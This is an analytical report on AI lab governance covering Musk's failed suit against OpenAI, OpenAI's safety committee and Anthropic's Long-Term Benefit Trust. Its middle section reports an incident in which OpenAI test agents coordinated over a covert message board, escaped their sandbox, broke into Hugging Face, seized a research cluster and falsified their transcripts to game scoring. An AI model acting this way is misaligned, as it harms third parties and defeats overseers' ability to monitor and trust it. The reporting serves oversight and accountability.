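Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to block OpenAI's conversion until the trial, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. His main evidence was a set of emails, including a 2015 reply of "Agree on all" to Altman's plans for a nonprofit and a 2017 threat to stop giving unless OpenAI committed to remaining one. But nobody had drawn up a gift agreement. The judge wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that it was a "toss-up" whether the gifts had created a charitable trust. She thought breaking such a trust would seriously harm the public, so she offered an early trial on that claim. She warned that the full case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

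In the same order, she accepted that Musk had standing as a donor, which OpenAI challenged again before the trial. Musk had given through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Fidelity that let a donor take a tax deduction at once and recommend later which charity should get the money. Because the firm owns the money in the meantime, OpenAI argued, among other things, that Musk had given up any interest in it. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, because accepting it would make a large share of charitable trusts harder to enforce. She left the question of whether Musk had attached any terms to his gifts for trial.

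A private person can therefore take an AGI project to court over its charter without the attorney general, if they gave the project money on identifiable terms. The precedent is fairly weak because a federal trial judge's reading of state law does not bind California courts.

Two claims went to trial: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit at someone else's expense without a right to it). Two days before jury selection, Fortune (2026) reported that Musk was seeking up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a return to nonprofit status. He was asking the judge to undo much of a restructuring that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had already agreed not to oppose.

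### The verdict of May 2026

The trial began on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion, but she adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

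No court has decided whether OpenAI abandoned its mission. The Decoder (2026) reported from the verdict form that the jurors answered only questions about the deadline. Both sides have nonetheless talked as if a court had decided the larger question. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" and said it showed that Musk had saved his claims to use against a competitor he could not beat in the market. Musk wrote that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity".

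Musk said he would appeal. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported on May 26 that his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on competition law. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the date by which Musk should have known of a breach is largely a question of fact. The judge said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

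The federal case took just over 21 months from filing to verdict, even though the judge had shortened the schedule. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it might apply only once the rival is likely to succeed within two years. If someone sued as soon as the promise applied and the case took as long as Musk's, OpenAI would have less than three months of those two years left to assist the rival. An appeal could easily take up that time.

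### When the clock starts

The limitation period, which is the time the law allows for bringing a claim, was three years for Musk's claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The period starts when the plaintiff discovers the breach, or has had enough warning that he should have discovered it. Musk's trust claim was therefore too late if he knew, or should have known, about the breach before August 2021.

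Musk had several warnings that OpenAI could point to. He testified that he began to suspect he was "being swindled" in 2017. Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit arm in 2018 and a draft of its announcement in 2019, and Musk replied to neither. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk answered that the change had been gradual and that OpenAI had hidden how far it went. Altman had told him in 2019 that the new arm's investors understood they "should never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman had also told him about the size of the cap on investors' returns or about OpenAI's transfer of nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion.

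After the verdict, Musk complained that the judge had given people a "free license to loot charities" as long as they hid it for a few years, according to UNB. This is an exaggeration, because the deadline to sue does not run against a plaintiff who had no way of knowing about the wrong. The jury's finding implies that Musk had enough warning. Deadlines also protect people who have relied on the existing arrangement. By the time Musk sued, Microsoft had committed more than $13 billion to OpenAI, and thousands of people had taken jobs there.

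Still, a guardian may be unable to prove a gradual breach until it is too late to sue. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit was still in control and that investors' returns were capped. By 2024 the change was much easier to show, but the deadline for suing over it had passed.

The capability gap could make this worse. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have noticed, and AI companies publish a great deal. A vague paragraph in a long technical report might start the limitations period for a donor who didn't understand it.

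California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so the short deadlines mainly affect private guardians, who usually find out about a breach later.

### A rival as guardian

OpenAI mainly argued, in and out of court, that Musk wanted to damage a competitor. He founded xAI in 2023, the year before he sued. In February 2025, while asking the judge to stop OpenAI from transferring its assets, he led a group that offered to buy all of them for $97.4 billion. His companies have also sued OpenAI. A judge dismissed one case, over trade secrets, in June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A Texas jury is due to hear another, over competition law, in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

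Musk's motives hurt him most with Attorney General Bonta, whose office refused his application to be a relator in April 2025. The office wrote that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome, whereas Musk appeared to want the charity's assets "for his own use" (MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025)). PYMNTS reported that his lawyers replied that he had no interest in buying OpenAI unless it gave up its nonprofit structure. In court, Gonzalez Rogers also noted that Musk's bid for OpenAI undermined his claim that a transfer would do irreparable harm.

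Musk's motives may also have hurt other critics of OpenAI. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote to Bonta that the arguments in another group's petition "echo those of OpenAI's competitors".

Musk's motives did not decide the case, however. Gonzalez Rogers gave him standing despite them, and a donor with no rival company would have missed the same deadline. The law can also make a selfish plaintiff less dangerous by controlling who receives the damages. Musk asked for them to go to the charity, but losing Altman and Brockman would still have weakened OpenAI and helped xAI.

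A bigger worry is that a rival can drop its case in exchange for a private benefit. In September 2026 Apple, OpenAI's co-defendant in the Texas case, settled with Musk's companies on undisclosed terms. Businesses normally settle this way, but a guardian who trades away a case for its own benefit has not enforced anything. Traynor's opinion in *Holt* offers some protection by making the attorney general a necessary party to a guardian's suit, so that someone represents the public.

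If a rival doesn't sue, there may be no private plaintiff at all, because few people could pay for nearly two years of litigation against a company valued at $852 billion. Musk also had emails from OpenAI's early years because he was a founder, but most rivals would start with less evidence.

### A donor and the promise to stop and assist

A donor would struggle to enforce the Charter's promise that OpenAI would stop competing with a rival and start assisting it. The terms of a gift are set when the donor gives it. OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, and by then he had given nearly three-quarters of what he would donate in total. His later payments covered office rent. He would have had to show that he paid the rent on condition that OpenAI kept the promise, and a judge had already found his emails about nonprofit status inconclusive.

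A new donor could do better with a gift agreement that includes the promise and requires the money to go elsewhere if OpenAI breaks it, as the foundation did at UCLA. But OpenAI no longer needs donations and could decline the gift.

A rival that OpenAI had promised to assist might claim a special interest in that promise. It would then have to convince a judge that it was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" while asking the court to give it its main competitor's staff or chips.

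### What came out in court

Musk lost, but his suit made public a good deal of information that neither attorney general had published after investigating for a year or more. Much of what each side in a lawsuit obtains from the other becomes public at trial.

Some of the evidence came from Brockman's private journal. In 2017, around the time he and Altman were assuring Musk that they supported the nonprofit, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He wrote this during a quarrel, and he and Altman testified that Musk had been demanding control of the company. At the trial, Brockman valued his stake at about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

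Other evidence showed how little the nonprofit had kept. The first cap on investors' returns was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share only in what remained after that. In 2018 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. In early 2022, well before ChatGPT's release, Altman shared a plan with Microsoft that included removing the nonprofit "from formal control".

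Most of this evidence concerned money and control, because those were the subjects of Musk's claims. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified about delayed releases, but a donor suing over a gift has no general right to see how the company tests its models. Such a suit would probably uncover much less about a breach inside the laboratory.

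## OpenAI's safety committee and the July 2026 agent attack

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more direct power over OpenAI than any other guardian. The restructuring agreements entitle the Foundation to the access it needs to the company's research, models and employees, so the SSC can get information by asking for it. A donor has to sue for it, and an attorney general has to send subpoenas that the company can resist. The SSC can also stop a release without persuading a judge. However, most of its members also help run the company.

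### The nonprofit's special shares

The Foundation controls the PBC through Class N shares, which nobody else holds. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, merge, sell material assets, or create other shares that vote for directors.

The other shareholders can also remove directors, though they cannot appoint them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), this takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could use this power against a director who put the mission ahead of their returns, but it would be hard. The Foundation held about 26% of the shares after the restructuring, so if it opposed the removal, roughly nine in ten of the other votes would have to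 be in favour. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

A bigger problem is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, all but Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sit on the PBC's board. If removing a PBC director takes a simple majority of the Foundation's board, at least four of those nine would have to vote to remove a colleague or themselves. The restructuring agreements require them to take annual training on their two sets of duties, which may remind them whose interests they are supposed to serve but doesn't make them independent.

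Several directors also run companies that are OpenAI customers. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major customer, and David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY. The Foundation also has a financial interest. It owns shares in the PBC and holds a warrant that entitles it to more if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the SSC favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

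The nonprofit's directors already tried to use their power over management in November 2023, when they fired Sam Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal right to fire him, but they couldn't have run the company without its staff, and Class N shares would not have changed that. D'Angelo is the only member of that board who still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy, and he now serves on the SSC.

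### What the committee can stop

Under the agreements, the SSC can halt releases, and everything it decides counts as a "safety and security issue", on which the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. If executives insisted that a release date was a commercial matter, the SSC could probably make it a safety matter by ruling on it.

Outsiders cannot check how far the SSC's power extends, because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or the 2024 board document that sets out its authority. The SSC's remit covers the development of models as well as their release. But a release gives OpenAI a reason to bring a model to the committee, and a model built only for OpenAI's own researchers is never released.

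Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the SSC, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" and many other occasions when the committee's requests for data had held up a model. He said he had met no pushback. This is the best public evidence that the SSC does something, though it came out in a trial where OpenAI had an interest in showing that its nonprofit still mattered. His testimony also leaves out which models the SSC delayed, for how long and why. The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays that mattered little to them.

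A harder decision after the July attack was whether to release OpenAI's next model, Astra, which the company had concluded might have a critical level of hacking ability. Its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, contained no safeguards for models at that level. OpenAI had last revised the framework in April 2025, so it also did not mention the SSC's power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising Astra's safeguards. OpenAI released Astra in early September, and the SSC had the final say, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI may have satisfied the committee with new precautions, but there is no public account of what the committee asked for.

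### Staff, a new director and a missing report

The SSC's part-time members still have no known staff of their own. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and in September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation and the PBC's board, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that his description ignores OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general.

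The SSC gained some expertise on September 9, when the Foundation appointed Christiano to meet the attorneys general's deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the SSC and may attend the PBC's board meetings but not vote.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which is a sensible way to judge his own committee too.

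The PBC's first report on its progress towards the mission could have provided some of that evidence. The PBC must publish one at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October. It had not appeared by early September, and there is no sign of it in news coverage since, although OpenAI may have released it quietly. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had used its powers, what staff and money it had, and how it learned of safety incidents. The group also wanted confirmation that the SSC's contractual rights would survive OpenAI's planned stock-market flotation.

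### Could the nonprofit make OpenAI stop and assist?

The Foundation comes closer than an attorney general or a donor to being able to enforce the OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it. It wouldn't need standing to sue, or a judge willing to interpret "value-aligned". The SSC could halt OpenAI's releases on the ground that a late race towards AGI was itself a safety problem, which was the Charter's reason for the promise. That would stop some of the competition, but OpenAI could still train models for its own use unless the SSC also treated that as a safety matter.

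Getting OpenAI to assist the rival would be harder. The SSC can require OpenAI to make its models safer, but that power does not obviously extend to sending researchers or chips to another company. For that, the Foundation would probably have to replace PBC directors until the board agreed. At least four people on both boards would have to support this, and it could wipe out much of the value of the Foundation's shares. Employees whose wealth is in OpenAI stock might also resist, as they did in 2023. The Foundation has most of the legal power it would need, but its directors have strong reasons not to use it.

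### What the agents did in July

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave AI agents a set of difficult security exercises and tried to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. To measure the models' full ability, it also switched off many of the safeguards that its customers' versions have.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the attack. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. They used flaws in that service to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for help.

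The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Many already had the answers they needed, but they had read about the test online and believed the scoring system would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version did not. Some agents refused to take part, and one reasoned that what it saw was "clearly infrastructure hacking". Most of the activity came from a model OpenAI had built for internal research and never intended to release, so the SSC would have had no release to review.

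### Who knew, and when

The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, and the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). "No record" means there is no public record of anyone telling the SSC or the attorneys general by that date.

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's staff | SSC | Attorneys general | Public |
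|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note on what becomes a message board | No sign that anyone noticed | No record | No record | Unaware |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission | One team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about this time | No record | No record | Unaware |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about agents probing the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop | No record | No record | Unaware |
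| July 4–7 | Agents' activity crashes the internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing | Security staff found that the service had an intruder with administrator's rights | No record | No record | Unaware |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again | No sign that anyone noticed | No record | No record | Unaware |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | No sign that anyone noticed | No record | No record | Unaware |
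| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | Knew of the break-in, but not that OpenAI's agents were behind it | No record beyond the public news | No record beyond the public news | Knew of the break-in, but not who was behind it |
| July 19 | Agents gain control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert prompted an investigation, with no known link to Hugging Face | No record | No record | As on July 16 |
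| July 20 | OpenAI compares evidence with Hugging Face | Knew that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | No record | No record | As on July 16 |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | Knew | Could know from the announcement | Could know from the announcement | Knew |

The earliest dated public reference to the SSC's involvement came three days later, on July 24, when, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review of the incident. Until August, the public did not know about the message board's origins in May. By the middle of that month, members of Congress were demanding urgent action, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

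In its lawsuit over the attack, the California Attorney General's Office notes OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report reflects slightly better on the company, because its own alert started the investigation on July 19, but that alert concerned activity on OpenAI's network. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that some of them matched the ones its attacker had taken.

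In that sense OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim. A guardian that depended on OpenAI for information could not have known about it before July 20, a week after the break-in ended. The SSC's right to see anything it needed would not have helped, because nobody at the company knew about the attack yet.

An internal team had seen agents reaching the internet more than six weeks before the attack, and the on-call staff knew about the message board two weeks before it. If OpenAI had required its staff to report every escape to the SSC, the committee would have had time to stop the tests, but it might not have done so. The on-call staff saw no need to stop them, and the committee's part-time directors, who had no technical staff of their own, could easily have accepted that judgement.

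OpenAI had not said by September whether the SSC knew about the earlier escapes, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by September 10, according to 凤凰网. If the committee knew in June and let the tests continue, it needs better judgement or more expert help. If nobody told it, OpenAI needs a rule about what staff must report to it. The company already reports problems to its suppliers. On July 6 it told the developer of the internal service about a flaw the agents had exploited.

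### METR's investigation

OpenAI did let outsiders examine the attack. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at its offices in July and August. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents divided the work among themselves, and one agent, during its active periods, handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on their board.

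The most worrying finding for a guardian is that some agents falsified their transcripts, the records of what each agent did and how it reasoned. Transcripts are the main evidence anyone would use to reconstruct such an attack. Agents studied ways to alter or delete these records because they expected the scoring system to read them. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale.

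METR had far better access than a court usually gets. OpenAI provided more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact, and invited the researchers back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. The material was still too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

OpenAI also set the scope of METR's review. It chose the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the escapes in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes. METR could therefore explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but outsiders have only OpenAI's account of who at the company had seen the warnings and whether anyone had told the SSC.

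OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR said that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the report noted it. METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. Its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future. They said this had affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. An investigator who needs an invitation will always have that worry. The SSC doesn't need one, and it could have commissioned a wider inquiry if it had the staff to run it.

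### OpenAI's reply and the changes since

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", said that it "should never have occurred", and accepted that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. It also said that its chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, had not been running on these tests. OpenAI estimated that its August monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate after improving its monitors with hindsight, so the estimate may be too optimistic for an attack that looks different.

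Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and paused some of its training for two weeks. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models as capable as those in the attack use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. It has also tightened its test environments and is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

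Another change addresses what went wrong in June. When one of the most severe alerts sounds, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. On November 9, OpenAI announced Control Room, which it described as a way to track and stop AI workloads. A week later, it named four outside groups as embedded assessors, who work inside the company.

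These steps should keep OpenAI better informed, which would also help the SSC. But the alerts OpenAI described in August go to researchers and security engineers, and OpenAI mentions no duty to tell the SSC in its summary of the changes. The committee still depends on employees or their managers deciding that something is worth passing on.

Three former employees have told the SSC that this may be getting less likely. In October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and two of OpenAI's advisory bodies, the three wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out",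 according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Even if that is true, an employee who noticed agents getting out of a test might now hesitate before telling anyone outside their team.

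## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) do not sit on the company's board and have no financial stake in it, whereas most members of OpenAI's safety committee are also directors of the business they oversee. The trustees have less direct power than that committee. Their main job is to choose directors, and they depend on those directors to keep Anthropic to its charter.

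That charter's central document is the certificate of incorporation, which commits Anthropic to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust has the same purpose. The wording has changed once. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 certificate referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

### What the trustees can and cannot do

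The trust gets its power from a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the Class T share earns no profits and carries no vote on general stockholder matters. It lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. The trust may therefore be able to choose only three directors freely, one short of a majority.

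If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to break its charter, they would probably talk to management first, since Anthropic says their role includes advising the board and the company's leaders. If that failed, they could remove directors and elect others, who could outvote the remaining three and order the chief executive to stop, or replace him. The trustees would not need a judge for any of this, so if determined, they could act faster than an attorney general or a donor. They would need to have replacements ready, though, because each empty seat would leave their side of the board with one fewer vote.

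OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but Anthropic's trustees can only choose directors who might. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the IPO filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. It wanted them to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before rushing to market.

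The trust's one share is far below the ownership threshold that Delaware sets for suits to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing requirement, so the trust does not rely on lawsuits.

Anthropic has to warn the trustees, without being asked, before it takes certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives two examples from the certificate in force before the company went public: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Like the 21 days' notice that OpenAI owes California's attorney general, the requirement mostly covers transactions. A dangerous training run would not trigger it unless the certificate also listed training runs.

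The trustees have to ask for anything else. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* a broad right to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse on certain grounds, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit to the trust.

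Those grounds are sensible, but the company first decides whether they apply. A bigger difficulty is that trustees must know what to ask for. There is no public sign that OpenAI's safety committee knew of the agents' first escapes, and an equally unaware trustee would have had no reason to request the logs. Anthropic's embedded assessors, who have access like an employee's, are more likely to come across such a problem.

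The trustees' backgrounds also affect what they would notice. By the time Anthropic filed its S-1, the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". People with these backgrounds can judge whether an executive is being evasive, but they would probably need help to judge whether a test of a model was any good.

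### Who guards the trust

Beneficiaries can sue the trustees of an ordinary trust, and an attorney general can sue those of a charitable one. A trust for a non-charitable purpose has neither enforcer, and English judges traditionally refused to recognise most such trusts. The playwright George Bernard Shaw, who died in 1950, left money to develop a new English alphabet. In 1957 a judge held that the trust was invalid because its purpose was not charitable and there was no beneficiary who could sue if the trustees spent the money on something else.

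Delaware removed this obstacle with section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, which recognises purpose trusts and allows the trust agreement to name someone to enforce them. Anthropic's agreement names the company and, according to Morley and colleagues, groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for a long enough time. The minimum holding period presumably excludes hedge funds that buy shares to start a dispute.

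The only people who can sue the trustees are therefore those the trustees are supposed to restrain. The trust must ensure that Anthropic balances its stockholders' interests against everyone else's, so a large investor could sue if the trustees picked directors who did not care about profit. If the trustees never challenged management, the same investor would have little reason to object, and members of the public would have a reason but no right to sue. Delaware's attorney general probably could not step in either, because a trust that must give weight to stockholders' profits is unlikely to count as a charity.

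This matters less than it might seem, because a court would intervene only if the trustees had broken the terms of the trust, and a duty to balance several interests leaves them plenty of discretion. The trustees have more to fear from people who can change or abolish the trust without going to court.

### The failsafe of 2023

The original design allowed important changes to the trust in three ways. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, since the trustees would then have been negotiating with their own appointees. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic planned for the required supermajority to grow as the trust gained power, because it expected that by then the company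 would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked AI companies' safety practices, criticized this third route in May 2024. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority needed to abolish the trust. If the threshold was 60% and a few investment funds held most of the votes, they could abolish it quickly, whereas at 95% a single stockholder with 6% could block them.

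Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's certificates of incorporation from the State of Delaware and posted them online. According to Longterm Wiki's machine-compiled page *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one threshold for overruling the trustees was 75% of certain voting power until November 2025, with majorities of the founders' and investors' stock as an alternative. If that is right, the founders and their main backers could have overruled the trustees without the support of smaller stockholders.

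The designers were open about this power. Morley and colleagues called it "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders' interests. Investors were putting billions of dollars into a company whose board would one day answer to five people with no money at risk. They would have been more reluctant if nothing could be done about trustees who proved foolish or were captured by a faction. Anthropic also described the trust as an experiment and noted that designers rarely get something like this right on the first try.

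This explains why Anthropic wanted a failsafe, but it doesn't explain the secrecy. Investors could presumably read the terms before they signed, but the public, for whose benefit the trust existed, had no way to check how strong it was. Even so, Fortune (2026) described in June a law paper that judged Anthropic's arrangement a better model than OpenAI's, despite the investors' power to end the trust.

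As late as October 7, 2026, loops could only infer how the trust might end. The certificate gave stockholders no way to override the trust. It allowed the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shares. Any rule for abolishing the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. Anthropic could have published the agreement at any time, but apparently did so only on October 26, more than three years after announcing the trust, when it wanted to sell shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists "the trust and founder agreements" among the exhibits to the company's filing.

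### What the stock market flotation changed

Anthropic's initial public offering closed on November 20, when Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. The offering introduced a new set of share classes, which changed who could overrule the trust.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | General stockholder matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
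| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |

The Class F share gives the founders a majority whenever stockholders vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Issuing new stock cannot dilute that majority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders could keep this control even if they gave away 98% of their shares. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share.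 If no four agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders' votes.

Big investors are now much less likely to join forces against the trust, which was the obvious worry in 2024. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside holders, have no general vote, and all the Class A stockholders together cannot outvote the founders. The filing warns buyers of Class A shares that they will generally be unable to affect any stockholder vote or board election.

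The power to overrule the trust has moved to people inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders (Class F) can overrule the trustees if the employees (Class E) join them. On this reading, the founders cannot do it alone, and outside stockholders cannot do it without the founders.

The employees' consent is a safeguard in some circumstances. Many people joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and founders who wanted to abolish the trust for money would have to explain themselves to these colleagues. The founders' motives may also help, since each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Anthropic says they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

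But the trust will need its power most when it disagrees with the founders about something large, such as whether to stop work on the company's most valuable model. The employees are then likely to side with the founders, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's employees won without any votes, whereas an alliance of founders and employees at Anthropic has a legal way to win. Rijo reports that Class E stock disappears when its holder joins a competitor, so an employee who resigns in protest and goes to work for a rival also gives up any say in the matter.

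The founders' share will lapse if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company for a period of 90 days. The Class T share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic has also planned for the end of the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions, but no one like the trustees would be choosing the directors.

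These arrangements are designed for the decades ahead. But if AGI arrives within the next few years, as many people in the industry expect, most of the founders will probably still be at Anthropic, and the trust will be in its weaker form when it has to deal with them.

### A majority that lasted about a month

The trust was slow to start appointing directors. Anthropic originally planned for the trust's forerunner, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, to elect a first director in 2023. The trust's first appointee, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in May 2024, the month Stein-Perlman published his essay. The second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, joined a year later.

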